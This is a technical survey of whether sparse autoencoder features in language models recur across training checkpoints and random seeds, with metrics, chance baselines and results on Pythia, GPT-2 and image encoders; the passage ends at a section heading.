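# Persistence through training and reappearance across random seeds as joint evidence that sparse features converge

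## Sparse features and the three ways of repeating the measurement

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts, called features, from a long list. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or mathematical prose. Some researchers therefore think features are natural units of the model, which any similar model would also learn.

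Two kinds of evidence bear on that idea. One is whether a feature persists as a single model trains, and the other is whether it reappears when the model is retrained from a different random seed. Both normally require training more than one SAE, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from the randomness of SAE training itself.

### Activations and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which later layers compute with. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the main activation passed from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 512 entries, so one can picture it as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation in layers where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately.

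Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret. These neurons are usually called "polysemantic". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

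The standard explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore give many concepts their own directions, but when one concept is active, others look slightly active as well. This interference does little harm if concepts are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint false signals.

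*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in a very small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were mostly zero, it kept more than two, in directions that were no longer perpendicular, which a purely linear network never did.

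Researchers now dispute whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons of real models. Nick Cammarata, one of the *Zoom In* researchers, argued in an October 2026 essay that most of these neurons are cleaner than they look. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now reads the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V-shaped contours, which also responds to flames and fox faces. In the essay, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay sets too loose a standard for a single meaning. If Cammarata is right, there is less need for SAEs to separate the meanings mixed within a neuron. Either way, whether SAE features recur remains an open question, because researchers can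 test a direction for recurrence without knowing why the neurons looked mixed.

### How an SAE works

An SAE approximates an activation $x$, a vector with $d$ entries, as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_i .$$

Each $w_i$ is a direction in activation space, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token, and $b$ is a constant offset. The set of $n$ directions is the dictionary. Usually $n$ is much larger than $d$. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer with 512 neurons. For any one token, nearly all the $z_i$ are zero.

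An encoder computes the strengths. In the older design it is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives a score for feature $i$, and the matching entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a threshold. The decoder then computes $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $w_i$. A feature thus has two parts, a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds when it is. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced the two to agree by making the decoder the transpose of the encoder. The baseline design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) lets them differ.

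Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute strengths, and it makes the code sparse. Designers also fix the length of each direction $w_i$. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

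As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose that, apart from the offset, an activation consists of a single feature with true strength $c$ and a direction of length one. The SAE then chooses the estimated strength $z$ that minimises $(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$. If $c$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, the minimum is at $z = c - \lambda/2$, so the estimate is too low by $\lambda/2$. If the feature is weaker than $\lambda/2$, the estimate is zero.

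*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) gives this shrinkage as its reason for using the newer TopK design. A TopK encoder computes the same kind of scores, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The number $k$ fixes the sparsity directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the SAE as picking $k$ vectors out of $n$ and rebuilding the input from their weighted sum. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that, with 32,768 features, TopK reconstructs activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity.

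Neither loss measures whether the learned features are correct. Cunningham and colleagues use the method in the hope that activations are sparse sums of unknown directions $g_1, g_2, \dots$ and that a good dictionary contains a close copy of each. Researchers can check this in a synthetic test because they chose the $g_j$, but in a real language model nobody knows what the $g_j$ are or whether they exist.

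### The claim that features are natural

The remaining checks are indirect. If a model contains a definite set of directions, and learns them because of the data rather than the chance details of one run, then the same directions should keep turning up in independent attempts to find them. The claim in question is therefore that training converges on the same features whatever the random seed.

The idea is older than SAEs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different starting weights. The four reached almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). To find out whether the networks had also learned the same features, the researchers matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the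 worst near 0.3. They concluded that some features form reliably, while others appear in one network but not another.

Olah and colleagues turned this into a general hypothesis, universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them.) They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, but admitted that the evidence was anecdotal. They also warned that a high correlation between features in two networks doesn't prove the features are the same, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could correlate strongly. Researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features if universality holds in a strong form, but would have to study a few important models one at a time if it is mostly false.

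*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests a weaker version of universality, which allows individual features to differ between models and requires only that the features as a whole have a similar geometric arrangement, up to rotation. The claim about seeds is stricter because it concerns individual features, but more lenient because the models share an architecture and a training corpus. Bricken and colleagues call agreement of this kind "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". Finding it would therefore be only modest support for the view that features are natural, but failing to find it would be a serious problem for that view.

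### What changes in each comparison

$D(m, t, s)$ is the dictionary produced by one SAE training run. The model seed $m$ sets the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. The checkpoint $t$ is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The dictionary seed $s$ sets the random choices in the SAE's own training. Everything else stays fixed, including the layer, the SAE design and the number of features. Three comparisons follow.

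| Comparison | Dictionaries | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same-model baseline | $D(m,t,s)$ and $D(m,t,s')$ | dictionary seed only |
| Persistence | $D(m,t,s)$ and $D(m,t',s')$, with $t'$ later than $t$ | checkpoint and dictionary |
| Cross-model reproduction | $D(m,t,s)$ and $D(m',t,s')$ | model seed and dictionary |

Only the same-model baseline changes a single variable. This baseline matters because SAE training doesn't always produce the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed $s$ alone and got substantially different dictionaries, which they attributed to a loss with many separate local minima.

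Persistence and cross-model reproduction both involve a second dictionary because an SAE fits the activations of one particular network. Another checkpoint or another model produces different activations, so the researcher trains a new SAE. (A crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on several checkpoints or models at once, is a way around this.)

Reusing the same seed number for both SAEs doesn't solve the problem. The two runs start from identical random weights but train on different activations, so they can settle in different minima of the loss. Across models, the shared start means little, because there is no reason to expect a given direction in one model's residual stream to carry the same information in another's. But when the activations are closely related, a shared start can make two dictionaries look more alike than independent runs would. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains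 a published result on adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, where every SAE began from the same seed.

A feature may fail to match because the second model never learned it or because the second SAE didn't recover it. Suppose 40% of the features in $D(m,t,s)$ have a match in $D(m',t,s')$. The second model may never have learned the other 60%. Or it may have learned all of them, and a fresh SAE recovers only 40% of what another SAE found, in which case the same-model baseline would also be about 40%. We can't distinguish these cases from the cross-model figure alone.

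Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on each, and matched every feature to the one in the other dictionary whose activity correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way, which is decent evidence that features recur better than neurons do. They give two possible explanations for the features with poor counterparts: the base models may have learned different features, or the two dictionaries may have divided the same material differently. Such differences are easy to find even within one model. Their 512-feature dictionary has one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), and their 4,096-feature dictionary has three.

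A successful match is also somewhat ambiguous. They note that it could mean either that the feature is not an artefact of dictionary training or that it is an artefact the training produces consistently.

### The models that make the comparisons possible

To vary $t$ and $m$, researchers need checkpoints and repeated training runs, but language model developers rarely publish either. Most of the research that is possible with public materials depends on two related collections.

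Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens and a whole run about 300 billion. The close spacing of the early checkpoints is useful because a model changes fastest then. However, the original suite has only one run for each size and dataset, so it varies $t$ but not $m$.

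van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, filled that gap with nine further runs for each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Together with the original run that makes ten values of $m$ per size, each with 154 checkpoints. Covering every model and checkpoint of one size would take 1,540 SAEs for a single layer and a single $s$, so any study has to choose a small part of the grid. The largest of these models is also tiny by current standards, and results on them may not carry over to bigger ones.

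In PolyPythias, a new seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. At 160 million parameters, the suite has six extra runs, three that vary only the data and three that vary only the weights, so researchers can ask which of the two makes a feature disappear at that size. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs (seeds 3 and 4) had sudden loss spikes during training and lower final accuracy. If a feature is missing from either run, its absence may be due more to these training problems than to the change of seed.

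The choice of $t$ affects how alike two models in the suite are, even when they are compared without an SAE. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five runs per size at a series of checkpoints. The runs grew sharply more alike between steps 16 and 256, then sharply less alike until about step 2,000. After that, runs of the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while runs of the smallest models ended roughly as far apart as they had started. The runs agree early because the models at that stage mostly reproduce overall word frequencies and ignore context. They diverge when they begin to use context, even though all of them are still getting better at predicting text.

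## Deciding when two features count as the same

A match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how matches were defined. Researchers have to choose a similarity score for features, a method for pairing features across two dictionaries, and a cutoff above which a pair counts as a match. They also need to know what score unrelated features would get.

### Scoring a pair of features

The most common score compares directions. For feature $i$ of one dictionary and feature $j$ of another, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

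$$c_{ij} = \frac{w_i \cdot w'_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w'_j \rVert}.$$

The decoder cosine of two features is the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It can be computed from the SAE weights alone, without any text, but it ignores the rule for when a feature is active. Paulo and Belrose therefore compare the encoder rows in the same way.

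A second score compares activity. The researcher runs both SAEs on the same tokens and correlates the strengths $z_i$ and $z'_j$. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use a version that doesn't subtract the means:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j'^2]}}.$$

For rare features, this is nearly the same as the ordinary correlation. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, subtracting the means changes the result by about 0.01.

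A cruder alternative looks only at where the features fire. If $A_i$ is the set of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, the overlap is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|A_i \cap A'_j|}{|A_i \cup A'_j|}.$$

The overlap $J$ gives faint activations as much weight as strong ones, and it penalises differences in how often the features fire. If one feature fires on four times as many tokens as the other, $J$ can't exceed 0.25, even if it fires on every token where the other does.

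Functional tests ask what the features do to the network. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer and $g$ the rest of the network. Ablating feature $i$ means subtracting its contribution $a_i = z_i w_i$ from every token, which changes the output by $\delta_i = g(h - a_i) - g(h)$. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablates a feature, separately ablates its match in another SAE, and compares the two changes:

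$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta'_j - \delta_i \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}.$$

The sums run over a set of images because Li works with image models. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, a pair just passes if removing the match has the same effect as removing the original feature, but half as large. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) instead replaces a feature with its match from another layer's SAE, then measures the variance explained and the model's error in predicting text.

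### Pairing and the 0.7 cutoff

Features come in no particular order, so a researcher has to find the pairs before counting them. Best-match assignment pairs each feature $i$ with the $j$ that has the highest $c_{ij}$. One-to-one assignment uses the permutation $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_i c_{i\pi(i)}$, which the Hungarian algorithm finds exactly.

Best-match and one-to-one assignment give different results when the dictionaries divide the same material into features differently. Suppose one dictionary has three base64 features, the other has one, and all four point in nearly the same direction. Best-match assignment pairs all three with the single feature, while one-to-one assignment pairs only one of them with it and matches the other two to whatever features are left over.

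This usually makes little difference when the dictionaries are the same size. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matched features either way. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods selected almost the same features, with an overlap of 0.978 (computed like $J$ above). They use best match because it takes much less computation and gives each feature its own score.

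The choice of score can matter more for some SAE designs than for others. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared two designs, TopK and MP-SAE, on Pythia-160M. Dictionaries of both designs scored 0.84 on one measure of agreement across seeds, but on another TopK scored 0.78 and MP-SAE 0.51. The MP-SAE dictionaries contained about 874 duplicated directions, compared with 15 for TopK, and best-match and one-to-one pairing can disagree when directions are duplicated.

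The usual cutoff is a cosine of 0.7, but studies apply it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues apply it only to the decoder cosine. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts their rule and, in its main experiments, counts a feature as stable only if it has a match in both of two other dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose are stricter about each pair, requiring the encoder and decoder matchings to pick the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Match rates reported "at 0.7" may therefore measure somewhat different things in different studies.

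Some evidence supports a cutoff in this region. Paulo and Belrose found that cosine similarities between matched features on Pythia-160M form two clusters, one high and one low. In one pair they selected as an example, with a cosine of 0.97, both features respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often". In another, at 0.75, both respond to percent signs. In a third, at 0.44, one feature responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation.

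Still, a cutoff of 0.7 is fairly loose. It allows matched directions to be about 46 degrees apart. At that angle, slightly more than half of one direction's squared length is orthogonal to the other, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cutoff, the share of stable features fell for every SAE design they tried, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same. The ranking is therefore safer to quote than the percentages.

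An average can hide how well individual features match. *PhysSAE* (2026), on networks trained to solve differential equations, treats a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency. That mean could come from every feature matching poorly, or from 30% of them matching at 0.95 and the rest at 0.1. Only the second case would suggest a core of natural features. *PhysSAE* also reports the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so readers can tell these cases apart.

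### What random directions would score

In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best of $n$ random candidates does better. The expected number with a cosine above $t$ is roughly $n\,e^{-dt^2/2}$, and setting this to one gives the approximate size of the best:

$$c_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}.$$

With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine a random direction should have with any feature is $\sqrt{2 \times 9.70 / 768} \approx 0.16$, though a finer calculation gives about 0.14. The usual cutoff of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions essentially never match.

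The chance level matters more for average scores and for narrow models. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a more exact version of the formula, whose predictions are within 0.03% of measured baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with $d = 128$, Liu found that the mean best cosine levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. In one layer of the wider Pythia-410M, dictionaries reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

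Comparing scores with chance also shows when an SAE hasn't trained for long enough. In Liu's arithmetic model, the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while agreement between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, which compares each score with the one random dictionaries get, reports the same pattern. In runs with little computing power, reconstruction could look finished while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind. A low match rate between two models, or two checkpoints, could therefore just mean that the SAEs needed more training.

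*Null-Calibrated Evaluation* also treats comparisons between seeds as dependent. Five dictionaries give ten pairs, but each dictionary appears in four of them, so one odd training run affects 40% of the comparisons. Counting the pairs as ten independent measurements would make the error bars too small.

Random directions are a fairly weak baseline, however, because trained directions don't spread evenly over the space. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the features which rarely recur effectively occupy only 59–65% of the available dimensions. If we put 16,384 random directions into 60% of 768 dimensions, the chance level rises from 0.16 to about 0.21, still far below 0.7. They also ran a more demanding control, training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of cutoffs, the stable share collapsed for the random-weight model but remained large for the trained GPT-2.

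Training tricks can also produce false agreement that comparison with a random dictionary would not detect. In Liu's experiments, restarting features that had stopped firing raised the mean best cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below the baseline trained without restarts.

### When the coordinates move

Decoder cosine works for two SAEs trained on one frozen model because both sets of directions describe the same activations in the same coordinates. Two models trained from different seeds do not share coordinates. If every activation in a model's residual stream is rotated by a matrix $R$, and the weights that read from and write to the stream are adjusted to match, the model computes the same thing as before, apart from some details of normalisation, but a feature's direction changes from $w$ to $Rw$. There is little reason for two training runs to settle on the same rotation,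 so even identical features can have a decoder cosine near zero.

*Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, tests this on nine seeds of Pythia-70M. From the second block onward, an SAE trained on one seed reconstructed the other seeds' activations worse than predicting their mean would. The researcher then computed the rotation that best aligned each model's activations with the first model's. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix, $\lVert R - I \rVert$, was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should give about $\sqrt{2d} = 32$.

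This is good evidence that the coordinates differ, but weaker evidence that the features are the same. In the post's control, SAEs explained 94–98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so success after rotation might show only that the models' activations have the same overall shape. The post also reports a mean best decoder cosine of 0.91–0.93 between the models before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with coordinates that differ by a random rotation, because learned directions should then score near chance, around 0.2. SAEs that start from the same random weights and change little during training would produce a similar figure, but we can't tell whether that happened here.

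Checkpoints of one run are an intermediate case because they start with the same coordinates, which then drift. The post compares steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70M run at one layer. One checkpoint's SAE failed on the other's activations, with an explained variance of −0.86, but this rose to 0.73 after a rotation with $\lVert R - I \rVert = 16.81$. The author calls this the most dubious result of the experiment because it rests on a single pair of checkpoints.

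Even so, the number is informative about the 0.7 cutoff. Averaged over all directions, the cosine between a direction and its rotated copy is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert R - I \rVert^2}{2d} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{1024} \approx 0.72.$$

A feature whose only change was the rotation would thus score almost exactly at the cutoff, and a little noise from SAE training would make many such features mistakenly look lost. The risk is greater for earlier checkpoints, because directions rotate sharply near step 1,000. Researchers can avoid this error by fitting the rotation first or by matching features on their activations.

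### Chance and uncertainty in activation scores

Activation correlation doesn't depend on coordinates, because a feature's strength on a token is a single number in any model, so Bricken and colleagues could use it to compare two transformers. However, its chance level depends on how often the features fire, and no simple formula gives it. If two features each fire on five tokens of the test text, always with equal strength, and happen to share one, their similarity $\rho$ is 0.2. If each fires on 5,000 tokens and they share one, $\rho$ is 0.0002. With thousands of candidates to choose from, a rare feature's best match can easily look better than it is.

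To estimate how well a feature would match by chance, a researcher can randomly reorder its activations across tokens, which preserves its firing frequency and strengths, and then search for the best match again. Matched and unmatched features often differ in frequency, and when they do, they need separate baselines. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, features that nearly always recur fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never recur.

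Shuffling tokens is still a weak baseline because it also destroys the correlations that come from the text. Related but distinct features, such as Olah and colleagues' detectors for fur and dog bodies, can score far above it. A stricter control keeps the real activations and compares each feature with the partner of another feature that fires about equally often.

The choice of text also adds uncertainty, which Suvorikova and colleagues quantify with confidence intervals. They replace the yes-or-no match with a plan $P$ for distributing the features of one dictionary over those of another. Each feature's weight is its share of the total squared activation, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight moved from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The plan minimizes the sum of $2(1 - \rho_{ij})P_{ij}$ over all pairs, plus a small term that spreads the weight out. Dividing $P_{ij}$ by the weight of feature $i$ gives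 the fraction of that feature assigned to $j$.

Five SAEs with 64 features each were trained on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories, and tested on stories about family and about animals. One pair of features, both responding to "mom", "dad" and "my", shows why it is useful to measure how much two features overlap. On the family stories, 98.75% of the first feature was matched to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second. The first feature is therefore roughly a part of the second, and simply labeling the two a match would not show this.

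They also tested whether these fractions were equal for the two topics, and rejected equality in 91 of 120 cases. The same two features can therefore correspond more closely on one kind of text than on another, even though both SAEs are fixed. The average cost differed only slightly between topics (about 2.6%), and with ten seeds the difference was not clearly different from zero in three larger models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The intervals can be too narrow when a few rare documents dominate the estimates, which is a concern for features that seldom fire.

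### Where direction and function disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity place no limits on each other, even for SAEs with perfect reconstruction, so one can be 1 while the other is 0. Suppose two dictionaries both use the same direction for two features, one active only on code and the other only on prose. The code feature from the first dictionary and the prose feature from the second have a cosine of 1 but never fire together. Conversely, if two perpendicular directions always occur together in the data, the features for them have identical activity but a cosine of 0.

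Feature splitting produces a milder disagreement between decoder cosine and activation similarity. If the three base64 features shared the single feature's direction and divided its squared activation equally, each would have a decoder cosine of 1 with it but an activation similarity of only $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$.

For effects on the output, both scores matter. If the rest of the network acts as a fixed linear map $J$, then the similarity of two ablations is

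$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} \cdot \cos(J w_i, J w'_j).$$

Two features' effects can be no more similar than their activations. Their directions matter only after the network has transformed them, so two directions that differ at one layer may have the same effect in later ones.

Li measured how often this matters in practice in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired every feature with its Hungarian match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed the output test. As controls, Li used a second SAE with random directions, used one trained on Gaussian noise, or shuffled the partners. Only one control pair out of many thousands passed.

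Every pair that passed had both its encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed:

| Setting | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, pass | Of these, fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 21% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 2,016 | 1,790 | 11% |

In these models, a high cosine was necessary but not sufficient for two features to have the same effect. The layer 6 SAEs did worst, perhaps partly because they were unusually dense, with 552 features active per token. Li also tried replacing each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other dictionary. This worked for at most 11 of the pairs with a cosine below 0.7 in any setting, so most of those features had not just been split up differently in the other dictionary.

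Li gives a formula that helps explain the failures. Before the later layers run, the difference between what two features contribute is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even at the best possible $r$, this stays above 0.25 unless $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would therefore exceed Li's tolerance at that layer even if the two features fired identically. When Li fitted cosine thresholds to predict the output test, the decoder threshold came out at 0.96.

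The formula can also substitute for the full test, and it takes much less computation. It predicted the outcome wrongly for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the fitted cosines, and at DINOv2 layer 6 it added about 0.01 seconds per pair instead of 1.08. It can be wrong because later layers can amplify a small difference. One pair passed at the layer and failed at the output on three separate sets of images.

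An SAE feature can have a high cosine with a true feature and still never fire when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features were known, and counted a feature as recovered if some SAE direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with it. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 recovered features had a match that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Some of these matches had cosines near 1.

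Part of the cause is that the toy model stores some features as opposite ends of one line, while an SAE feature can fire only at one end. Keeping the sign of the cosine would rule out those errors. It would not help with the remaining cases, where TopK selection drops the matching feature because other features have larger activations. Bal's check on a public SAE for GPT-2 small was too small to settle how common the problem is in real models. Of seven features recovered from 83 concepts, one had a match that never fired.

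Li's test compares two changes to the output of a single network. Image encoders trained from different seeds could output vectors in different coordinates, in which case the comparison would fail for the same reason that decoder cosine does. Two language models with the same vocabulary, however, assign probabilities to the same list of next tokens, so a researcher could ablate a feature in one model and its match in the other, then compare the changes in those probabilities without aligning anything.

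## How much a dictionary changes when only its own seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. 42% of the features had a match under a strict rule, which required matching by encoder and matching by decoder to pair a feature with the same feature in the other SAE. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% had a match.

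Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Position*. They reported a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, and argued that researchers can get repeatable dictionaries if they choose the design and settings carefully. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the scores measure different things.

### What the 30% and the 0.80 measure

The 30% is the share of features that pass the strict rule, which also requires both cosines to be at least 0.7. The rule ignores how far a pair is from that threshold, so a pair at 0.71 counts as much as a perfect match and a pair at 0.69 doesn't count.

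The 0.80 is an average with no cutoff. Song and colleagues pair the features one-to-one and take the mean absolute decoder cosine:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert c_{i\pi(i)}\rvert .$$

A pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) of 0.80 is an average over pairs of features, so it can result from very different numbers of matches. If a fraction $s$ of the pairs have cosines of at least 0.7, the average can't exceed $s + 0.7(1-s)$, so $s$ must be at least one third. It could also be 100%, for example if every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.80. In Song and colleagues' breakdown, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed a cutoff of 0.7. Requiring the encoders to agree as well could only lower that percentage.

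PW-MCC also has a baseline above zero, since even random directions would have matches with cosines of around 0.14 in a model of this width.

The experiments differed too. Song and colleagues used half as many features as Paulo and Belrose did on the same model, and took activations from the residual stream. For each SAE design, they tried a range of settings and kept the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. They therefore reached 0.80 by tuning for consistency, and an SAE tuned for something else may well score lower.

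### A reappearance probability for each feature

With only two dictionaries, we can't tell whether the same features would go unmatched with other seeds or whether they were unmatched by chance, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other eight dictionaries, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would be missing from all eight. The actual share was about 35%, so features must differ a lot in how readily they recur.

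Gerasimov and colleagues measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, on a billion tokens. Again only the starting weights differed. They took one SAE as the anchor and checked each of its features against the other $N = 95$:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(w_i^{(0)}, w_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

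The bracketed term is 1 if dictionary $k$ contains a match and 0 otherwise, so $\hat p_i$ estimates the feature's reappearance probability. With 95 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.04 for a feature whose true probability is 0.75. With only two comparisons, a feature whose true probability is 0.8 would match in both 64% of the time and so look perfectly stable.

The mean of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. This is a same-model baseline because it is the share of features that have a match in a dictionary trained with a new seed, judged here by decoder cosine alone.

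The distribution has two peaks, one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By these cutoffs, 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable in their comparison of SAE designs. Their comparison of layers gives 45% and 8% for the same layer, width and sparsity, so these percentages are approximate. The remaining 38% to 47% of features fall in between, and they must average roughly 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75.

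To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, the researchers set the strengths of a random set of stable features to zero, rebuilt the activations, and fed the result back into GPT-2. They did the same with four times as many unstable features, because unstable ones fire less often. Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

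Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from examples of where it fires. Among the better explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Typical unstable features fire on words that start with "Tro" or contain "wr", while typical stable ones fire on reflexive pronouns or on phrases like "as described above". GPT-5 sorted 88 of 100 features into the right group using only the explanations.

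Paulo and Belrose found that features present in only one dictionary had lower explanation scores on average, but many still scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its best match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features.

### The same plane with different axes

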